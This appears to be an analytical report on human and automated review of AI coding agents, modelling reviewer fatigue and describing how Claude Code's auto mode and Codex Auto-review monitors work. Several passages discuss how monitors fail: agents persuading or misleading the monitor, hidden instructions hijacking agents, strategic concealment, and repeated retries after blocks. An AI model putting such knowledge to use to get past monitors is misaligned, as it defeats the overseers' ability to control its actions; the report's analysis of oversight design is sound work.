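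All the people in these tests were simulated, and they followed the type of curve FALCON was built to handle. They never recovered during a session, they recovered completely between sessions, and easy cases tired them as much as hard ones. FALCON also beat the other methods on a curve based on a 1997 study of people reading mammograms, in which the share of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. Using data from that study makes the size of the decline more believable, but a simulated person still made the decisions, on images of colon tissue.

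FALCON counts every mistake equally, which is a bigger obstacle to using it as a monitor. If one request in a thousand is harmful, a reviewer who approves everything is 99.9% accurate, so software that maximises accuracy would rate that reviewer as almost perfect. A monitor needs separate curves for h and f, weighted by L and B, and nobody has yet measured those curves in people who review agents' actions.

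### More review, less safety

Turan applied the idea to coding agents, using the 125 deliberately difficult actions described earlier. The simulated reviewer's reliability after handling ℓ requests is:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 · max(0, ℓ − C))

C is the reviewer's capacity. With C = 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action for the first 25 requests. Reliability then falls by two percentage points with each further request, reaching its minimum of 20% after 65 requests in total. Turan's monitor gives each action a risk score and escalates everything above a threshold. It allows the rest because it cannot block actions.

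If the threshold is too high, the monitor lets dangerous actions through, and if it's too low, the reviewer tires and approves them. Turan varied the threshold to find the escalation rate at which the fewest dangerous actions ran.

| Capacity (C) | Best share to escalate | Dangerous actions that ran at that share | Dangerous actions that ran when the monitor escalated everything |
|---|---|---|---|
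| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating everything was close to the best policy with a perfect reviewer, but it now lets through 13 to 17 percentage points more of the dangerous actions than the best threshold does.

Turan assumed the shape of the curve and didn't fit it to data from people. With that assumption and a monitor that can rank actions at least roughly by risk, the best share to escalate will always be below 100%, so the simulation isn't evidence that real reviewers behave this way. The figures of 64% and 72% also depend on the order of the actions. If the dangerous actions were spread evenly through the 125, the formula predicts that about 61%, 51% and 35% of them would get through when the monitor escalated everything. Turan's figures are all higher, which suggests that the dangerous actions tended to come late.

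The simulated reviewer is also far better than the ones Anthropic tested. Even at its most exhausted, it catches 20% of dangerous actions, more than they caught when fresh. Because Turan picked hard cases, the best share of 64% in this test is almost useless for estimating the best share in ordinary work, which is probably a few per cent at most.

### Reviewers who choose how hard to look

In all these models, reviewers get worse because requests tire them. But a reviewer may also reasonably decide that most requests aren't worth reading, which economists call rational inattention. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) describes the standard version, in which people maximise their expected payoff minus the mental effort of processing information.

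Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out how long someone should spend checking work that may contain an error. Suppose that finding an error takes κ minutes on average if there is one, and that the chance of still not having found it after t minutes is e^(−t/κ). Missing the error loses L minutes later, and fixing it now takes R minutes. An extra minute of checking is then worth q · e^(−t/κ) · (L − R)/κ. The checker should stop when that falls to one minute, which happens when:

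q · e^(−t/κ) = κ/(L − R)

Call the right side q₀. If the share of work with errors is below q₀, checking isn't worthwhile at all. If it is above q₀, the checker should keep going until the chance of a remaining error has fallen to q₀, which gives a hit rate of:

h = 1 − q₀/q

With Lijo's illustrative figures of κ = 5, R = 10 and L = 600, q₀ is about 0.85%.

| Share of requests that are harmful | Time spent on each | Hit rate |
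|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | None | 0 |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% |
| 4.5% | 8.3 minutes | 81% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% |

The times are too long for most commands, but a smaller κ would shorten them without changing the pattern. Careful reading is worthwhile only if enough of the requests are harmful, so a monitor that filters out harmless actions can raise h as well as save time. The filter in the earlier example raised the harmful share from 0.1% to 4.5%. With Lijo's figures, that increase would take a rational reviewer from reading nothing to catching about four fifths of the harmful requests.

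This makes indiscriminate asking even worse than fatigue does. Suppose the requests in the session of 100 actions look alike, so the reviewer knows only the average risk. If the monitor asks about only the ten risky actions, 5% of the requests are harmful, and the reviewer reads them carefully and catches 0.42 harmful actions on average. If it asks about all 100, the ninety routine requests lower the average risk to 0.59%. That is below q₀, so reading isn't worth the reviewer's time, and they read none of the requests even though they aren't tired.

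The relevant L is the loss the reviewer expects to bear. If the reviewer expects to lose 60 minutes to a missed error, rather than the 600 the company would lose, q₀ rises to 10%, and the reviewer won't read even the filtered requests. This may partly explain why Anthropic's testers, who had no stake in the files, approved so many dangerous commands.

Reviewers also need to know how risky the requests are. Lijo calculates that someone who underestimates the error rate tenfold will save about 12 minutes of work per task but lose 33.5 minutes overall once missed errors are counted, while someone who overestimates it tenfold will lose only 7. So if a monitor filters out most harmless actions and reviewers conclude that the rest must be safe, the company may lose much of the filter's benefit. Telling reviewers the true share of harmful requests would help, and when the share is uncertain, it's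 better to overestimate it.

Lijo tested part of the model on an AI reviewer that checked figures in short briefs against company filings. The reviewer checked more when told errors were more common, but it tended to check everything or nothing. When told errors were ten times rarer than they were, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, up from none.

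The evidence on people is mixed. In Wolfe and colleagues' searches, people missed fewer targets when targets were more common, but filtering didn't lead Yan's participants to reject a larger share of the unauthorised requests. *Robust Predictions in Games with Rational Inattention* (2023) warns that the theory usually requires hard-to-verify assumptions about how people acquire information. Lijo's formula is therefore not a safe way to estimate a reviewer's hit rate.

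*Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) adds a queue to a similar model. Each minute spent on one item delays everything behind it, and the resulting loss per minute, θ, rises with congestion. The reviewer should skip any item whose probability of error is below θ/(κK), where K is the loss from a missed error. κ now measures how quickly the reviewer finds errors, so a higher value is better.

In the example, the value of a minute of the reviewer's time settles at 0.43 in ordinary conditions, and the reviewer skips items with less than about an 11% chance of error. When risky items become more common, the queue grows and the value of a minute rises to 1.32, so the reviewer skips everything below 33%. An item with a 30% chance of error, which would have received a check that catches about 64% of errors, now goes unchecked.

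A higher share of harmful requests makes each one more worth reading, but it can create a queue that reviewers don't have time to read. Filtering out harmless actions avoids this problem because it raises the harmful share while reducing the number of requests. If the harmful share rises because agents have started to misbehave, the company needs to add reviewers or block more actions.

### When a single price is enough

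Few companies will calculate V(n) for every load, so in practice it matters whether a monitor can instead account for reviewers' attention by adding the same fixed amount to c for each request.

A fixed amount can work if the company knows h reasonably well and each request does about the same damage to later answers. The amount doesn't have to be accurate. In the session of 100 actions, the shadow price of a routine request falls from about 12 to nearly zero as the risky actions pass. But with any fixed amount between 0.7 and 73, the monitor would ask about all ten risky actions and no others, because the routine requests are worth so much less than the risky ones. The company has to choose the amount more carefully when many actions are close in value.

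Bid prices also work better when there are many requests. *Learned spatial opportunity cost admission for ride-hailing with calibrated thresholds* (2026) cites a 1998 result by Talluri and van Ryzin that accepting bookings by bid price may not be optimal at small volumes but approaches optimal as capacity and sales grow. A pool of reviewers who handle thousands of requests a week is closer to the high-volume case than one developer who answers ten a day.

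A fixed price works badly if h drops suddenly. Suppose h stays at 0.17 for 20 requests and then falls to 0.05. A routine request does no later damage if the session ends before the drop, but if it pushes a risky action past the drop, the loss is 0.05 × 0.12 × 10,000 = 60. No single price suits both cases. A limit of 20 requests would work better, provided the company knows where the drop is.

Often the company won't know, because missed actions are hard to see. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that undetected errors increase with the volume of work, while institutions see and respond only to the errors that reviewers catch. If reviewers see 100 harmful requests a month and h falls from 0.17 to 0.05, the number they catch falls from 17 to 5. The agents will seem safer to a manager who sees only the rejections. The natural response is to relax, when the company should be treating reviewers'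 attention as scarcer than before.

Slow recovery makes a request's shadow price harder to estimate because the damage outlasts the session. If reviewers recovered fully overnight, the last request of the day would have no shadow price. Suppose instead that the decline it causes halves each night and that ten risky actions arrive every day. The last request then causes a loss of 6 the next day, 3 the day after, and 12 in total, as much as the first request did in the original example. Overnight recovery may have been only partial in Vance and colleagues' study of security warnings, and the code reviewers in Yu and colleagues' study became more lenient over months. A shadow price based on a single day's work could therefore be much too low.

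A fixed penalty per request also fails if an agent can influence how many requests the reviewer receives or how they are worded, because the reviewer's hit rate then depends partly on the agent under review.

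## How current agent products decide what reaches a person

Claude Code's auto mode, which sends an agent's actions to a monitor instead of the user, is the best-documented product of this kind. Anthropic described its design in March 2026 and made it the default for many users in August. Auto mode nearly always allows or blocks a single doubtful action rather than asking a person about it, and the formulas largely explain why.

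### Three tiers of action

Many actions never reach the monitor. Anthropic's first tier contains tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, and whatever the user has chosen to always allow. The second tier contains edits to files inside the project. These edits may well be wrong, so q isn't especially low, but L is small because programmers can undo them with version control. The monitor examines everything else, including shell commands, requests to websites, and changes to files outside the project.

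When a user turns on auto mode, Claude Code suspends any rule that would let the agent run almost anything, such as one that allows every Python command. Otherwise the most dangerous commands could run without the monitor checking them. Narrow rules, such as permission to run a project's tests, still apply.

The monitor is a language model that works in two steps. In the first, it gives a one-word verdict, with instructions to block if in doubt. If the verdict is to block, the model goes over the same material again and reasons about it before deciding. Anthropic measured how often each version made mistakes:

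| Test | First step alone | Both steps |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, from 10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overreaching actions missed, from 52 real cases | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks missed, from 1,000 synthetic attempts | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The 17% is the most important figure and the least certain. It represents about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected the test cases from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the test excludes overreach that nobody noticed, which the monitor may miss more often.

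The second step keeps 8.1% of harmless actions from being blocked but lets through another 10.4% of the overreaching ones. With the earlier losses of L = 1000 and B = 20, it lowers expected loss as long as fewer than about 1.5% of actions are harmful. If B were only 2, the limit would be about 0.16%. The case for the second step is therefore weaker when an agent can recover easily from a wrong block.

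Anthropic has changed the monitor since March. It now runs on a newer model, and its list of forbidden actions is much longer, so its current error rates may differ. Some rules are looser, however. The March rules blocked agents from sending changes directly to a project's main branch, but Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists this among the actions the monitor normally allows if the changes pass its other checks.

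### Why agents shouldn't judge their own actions

The makers of these products have good reasons to use a separate monitor, although it would be simpler to let the agent decide when to ask, since it already has its goal. Trębacz and colleagues point out that OpenAI optimises its main agent to complete the user's task, which creates pressure to treat an approval step as an obstacle.

Even an aligned agent is poor at judging its own mistakes. If it mistakes a shared branch for its own, the error that leads it to propose deleting the branch will also make it underestimate the probability of harm. If instructions hidden in a web page have hijacked the agent, the attacker can influence its risk estimate too.

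A separate monitor is less useful if the agent can persuade it to approve actions. Anthropic therefore gives its monitor the user's messages and the agent's actions, but removes the agent's explanations and tool outputs. When the company included this material, the monitor did worse on the overreaching actions. A version given only the actions missed the fewest overreaching ones, but it blocked actions that users had clearly requested.

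Removing the output means the monitor sometimes can't trace where a detail came from. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job abc123, the monitor can't check whether the agent looked up that ID or made it up.

OpenAI made a different choice for Auto-review, the equivalent feature in its coding agent Codex. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the monitor sees the agent's visible messages and relevant tool output, but not its private reasoning, and can run its own read-only checks. This access should help the monitor establish the facts, but it also gives a hijacked agent more ways to mislead it. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled Auto-review into approving commands.

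The problem comes up again when one agent delegates work to another. The second agent gets its instructions from the first, so a monitor that checks only the second agent's session will treat everything as authorised by the user. Anthropic's monitor therefore also checks the instructions at delegation, when it can still compare them with what the user said.

Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review isn't a defence against an agent that strategically hides its intentions. Such an agent could write a request that looks harmless, or do damage where Auto-review doesn't check. A separate monitor may also share some of the agent's blind spots, especially if the same company trained both.

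### Cheaper blocks and smaller accidents

After a wrong block, the agent usually only has to try again. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, Auto-review examined 720 and denied seven. The agent found a safer alternative in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. So B is often very small, though it sometimes includes interrupting the user with a question.

If B is smaller than c, asking is never the best option, however good the reviewer is, because blocking loses at most B and asking loses at least c.

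A sandbox instead lowers L by restricting which files a program can change and whether it can use the network, so a harmful command does less damage. In Claude Code, users can let commands run inside the sandbox without approval. Commands that can't run there, such as those that need to reach an unapproved website, go through the normal permission process. Anthropic says its sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%, according to the software news site InfoQ (2026).

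Restricting an agent's access to data has a similar effect. Anthropic notes that a company can deploy an agent with read-only access to a database much more widely than one that can change live data.

The table shows how a lower B or L changes the range of q in which asking is best, with c = 1. The last column uses the 13.6% hit rate of Anthropic's testers and a false rejection rate of 3%.

| Losses | Perfect reviewer | Reviewer like Anthropic's testers |
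|---|---|---|
| L = 1000, B = 20 | 0.001 to 0.95 | 0.012 to 0.021 |
| L = 1000, B = 2 | 0.001 to 0.5 | Never |
| L = 50, B = 20 | 0.02 to 0.95 | 0.22 to 0.29 |
| L = 50, B = 2 | 0.02 to 0.5 | Never |

With L = 1000, asking a poor reviewer is never worthwhile if B is less than 9.5 times c. This is the best argument for auto mode's tendency to block rather than ask.

With a perfect reviewer, lowering L narrows the range by raising its lower end. With a poor reviewer, lowering L widens the range and moves it up to probabilities of harm that few ordinary actions reach, but the most that asking can save falls from 1.1 to 0.5.

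Neither measure works for every action. A command inside Claude Code's sandbox can still delete the folder the user is working in. Version control can restore a file but can't retrieve a password the agent has posted on a public website. Anthropic designed the monitor never to approve such leaks, even if the user agrees to them. A user who wants to send the data has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

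### When the software finally asks

If auto mode's monitor blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code stops relying on it and asks the user about the next action. If the user approves, auto mode resumes.

These limits depend on how often the monitor blocks the agent, not on how risky any one action is. At the March rate of 0.4%, an agent would take 5,000 harmless actions on average to reach 20 wrong blocks. Three wrong blocks in a row would almost never happen if the errors were independent, so a streak probably means the agent keeps trying similar actions. Those actions may be dangerous, but Anthropic says the usual reason for repeated blocks is that the monitor lacks information about the company's systems. The user may therefore still see mostly false alarms.

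Codex has a similar limit. The version OpenAI documented in May 2026 stops the agent's current turn after three denials in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. Auto-review normally denies about 1% of requests, so ten in 50 is roughly 20 times the usual rate. A moving window responds to a sudden change in the agent's behaviour, whereas a limit of 20 total denials will eventually interrupt any agent that runs long enough.

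| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What runs without review | Reading, edits inside the project, and actions that the user's narrow rules allow | Whatever the sandbox permits |
| What the monitor sees | The user's messages and the agent's actions | Also the agent's visible messages and tool output |
| What happens after a block | The agent looks for another way | The agent looks for a safer way or asks the user |
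| Limit on blocks | Three in a row or 20 in a session | Three in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews |
| How a user can overrule a block | By naming the specific action, though some blocks stay in place | By approving one retry, which the monitor checks again |

Anthropic originally ended a run that had nobody to ask when it reached either limit. Since March, it has changed this so that the blocked action still doesn't run, but the agent carries on. This avoids losing hours of work to a few false alarms, but it also gives a persistent agent more attempts. If the monitor missed each harmful attempt with an independent 17% probability, at least one of ten would get through 84% of the time. The true figure is probably lower, because the monitor will often block similar commands for the same reason, so real attempts aren't independent.

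Anthropic has also changed how Claude Code handles attempts to delete a critical folder, such as the user's home directory. In September, auto mode's monitor decided whether to allow the deletion. By late November, Claude Code asked the user in the terminal and refused the deletion if nobody answered within two minutes. This is much safer than the rule in Electric Elves, where an agent went ahead with its best guess if its user hadn't replied in five minutes.

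If three of these countdowns run out in a session, Claude Code stops showing them and refuses further deletions of this kind until the user sends a new message. This rule is the closest either product comes to tracking the reviewer's state, because it treats silence as a sign that the user has gone away. But someone who approves every prompt in half a second still counts as present. Neither company describes estimating how tired its users are or how carefully they read.

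Mitchell and colleagues find a similar gap at Amazon's cloud business AWS and the software company Salesforce. They say both discuss the role of a person in the loop, but not how people tend to behave when they have to stay engaged for a long time.

Claude Code also lets users approve a whole plan before the agent changes anything, and then let auto mode carry it out. This seems a better use of attention than approving each command, since users reject plans far more often than single commands. But auto mode encourages the agent to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions. People are usually good at answering those, so asking fewer of them may save attention that would have been useful.

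### Whether auto mode reduces harm

Anthropic's monitor caught far more of the planted commands than the testers did. Anthropic's evidence from real work is its August comparison of flagged sessions, in which 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

Anthropic used only accounts that had agreed to share data. It counted harm as serious if the language model grading the sessions scored it at least 7 out of 10, a level that meant harm such as deleting rows from a live database. Auto mode also did better at every other level of severity.

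The percentages are shares of flagged sessions, though, and Anthropic doesn't say what share of manual or auto mode sessions it flagged. Suppose that six in every 10,000 sessions were seriously harmful in both modes, and that the safety systems flagged 95 in every 10,000 manual sessions and 250 in every 10,000 auto mode sessions, including all six harmful ones each time. The shares would then be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though auto mode had prevented no serious harm. Auto mode could have the higher flag rate if the safety systems also flagged dangerous commands that the monitor then blocked.

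Users chose their own mode, so cautious people might have stuck with manual approval, or people might have used manual approval for riskier work. Agents also work for longer in auto mode, which probably biases the comparison against it because each session has more opportunities for something to go wrong. A fairer comparison would assign the modes at random and count serious harms per thousand actions.

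Outside tests give a better idea of how well the monitor catches attacks. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve the monitor, and its miss rate on the whole set fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the improved monitor caught about half of those the original had missed, but missed about 2% of those the original had caught.

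Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test whether hidden instructions could make agents do things like leak private data. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three Claude models in auto mode. But recent Claude models resisted nearly every attack even without a monitor (0.09% succeeded), so the test provides very little evidence about how much the monitor adds. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Auto-review cut the success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%, which is clearer evidence that a monitor can help. OpenAI updated Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published these results, so its current rate may differ.

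Simon Willison, a software developer, accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but wants more independent confirmation that it stops hidden instructions. In his example, a software package's instructions tell the agent to fetch files with a helper program before running the tests. If that program secretly steals data, he doesn't see how any version of auto mode could catch it. He would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm, which amounts to lowering L instead of estimating q.

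### Asking less or reviewing better

Companies can respond to poor human review by using less of it. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) describes the team's goal as the least human review time that doesn't raise the number of incidents or reverted changes. An error nobody has noticed doesn't cause an incident or a revert, so the team could cut review too far before either number rises.

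InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) reports that PyTorch, a widely used machine learning project, now lets an AI reviewer approve code changes from its own maintainers. The tool is an open-source version of Meta's system for low-risk changes, which combines safety checks, a risk score and a language model's review. People still check the risky changes.

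Mitchell and colleagues think developers should put much more effort into helping people review well. Many of their proposals add friction by requiring some deliberate effort before someone can approve. A reviewer might have to write down their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, so that it doesn't sway them. Or they might have to answer the question "what assumption does this approval rest on?" The software could also offer several ways to proceed instead of a yes-or-no question, which would make it harder to approve by reflex.

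They also want agents to finish a logical unit of work and present the related changes together. This seems promising, because reviewers in the earlier experiment with report.csv did better when they could see how the current action followed from earlier ones. But it only works for changes that the agent can prepare without doing any damage. It wouldn't help with deleted files, for example, because reviewing a complete record of the deletion afterwards won't restore them.

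Some proposals would change the organisation rather than the software. Companies could enforce breaks, share long-running tasks between several people, or rotate reviewers between work with and without AI. They could also assign reviewers who don't benefit from an approval. With coding agents, the reviewer usually does benefit, because they are the developer who wants the task finished.

Mitchell and colleagues also propose that companies monitor the review process itself. If people spend less time on each request while approving just as many, or stop asking for information when the stakes rise, their attention may be slipping. Tracking these signs would provide roughly the estimate of the reviewer's state that Claude Code and Codex lack, though it would be imperfect because experienced reviewers also get faster.

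They respond to three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that judging a search result is much easier than keeping track of a plan while an agent carries it out, and that agents are improving too quickly for people to catch up. Yu and colleagues found that code reviewers became more lenient with experience, which could support either side.

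Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with the objection that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, but they point out that explanations can be wrong and that no interface can fix the tiredness that comes from hours of approvals. They reject the idea that better-aligned models will make oversight unnecessary, because nobody has shown that such models are possible and existing rules require oversight now.

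The two camps agree on several points. Mitchell and colleagues call expert attention scarce, and they support automatic checks and clear limits on what an agent may do without asking, both of which auto mode has. The camps disagree mostly about whether to put effort into improving the human reviews that remain. The evidence for automation is more direct, but much of it comes from companies that sell the products. The case for better review relies heavily on research into other kinds of automation, and Mitchell and colleagues call for more experiments.

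The formula shows how much better reviewers would have to do to justify added friction. With L = 1000 and B = 20, a reviewer like Anthropic's testers saves at most 1.1 per request. If friction doubled c from 1 to 2, h would only have to rise from 0.136 to 0.19 to make up for this on the most doubtful actions, provided that f stayed the same. If friction raised c to 5, h would have to reach 0.34. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers improved by more than this when they got better information, so the target doesn't seem unreasonable. Adding friction to every routine request would still waste a lot of time, so it makes most sense after a monitor has removed most of them.

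Anthropic's advice combines the two approaches. It recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that a company's customers rely on. High stakes alone are a poor reason to ask a careless reviewer, but a developer who sets aside time to check one change to a live database can give it much more attention than the people in Anthropic's own test, who missed most dangerous commands while clicking through dozens of prompts in an unfamiliar project.

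Users can follow this advice by writing rules that make Claude Code ask before running certain commands, even in auto mode. These rules match the command as written, so a rule about one way of changing a database may not cover another.

### When the law requires oversight

So far, a company could skip a review whenever it expected the review to lose more than it saved. A legal duty to review removes that option. The company still wants the lowest expected loss, but it can choose only among policies that meet the duty, however high c is.

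Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include software that screens job applicants but would not normally include an agent that tidies up code branches. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise, people must be able to watch for anomalies, stay aware that they may rely too much on the system, interpret its output, and intervene, override or reverse what it does. The article doesn't generally require a person to approve every action, but a reviewer who approves everything without reading it would hardly meet its standard of effective oversight.

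Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 14 was to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying this to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, so companies need to check which date is in force.

A company should decide for itself when a review is mandatory, rather than leave that decision to a risk score or the agent. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) proposes that developers declare human checkpoints in advance, in the specification that sets out what the agents may do. The software that runs the agents enforces the specification, so compliance doesn't depend on an agent's self-restraint. Claude Code has a simpler version, in which an organisation can require a person's approval for certain connections to other software. Those requests go straight to the user, and the monitor can't approve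 them.

Mandatory reviews also use the same attention as optional ones. In the earlier session where h fell from 0.17 to 0.05 over 50 requests, 40 mandatory reviews would lower it to about 0.074. With L = 1000, B = 20, c = 1 and f = 0.03, that is too low to justify any optional request. The company would need to add a second reviewer or let the monitor decide everything else.
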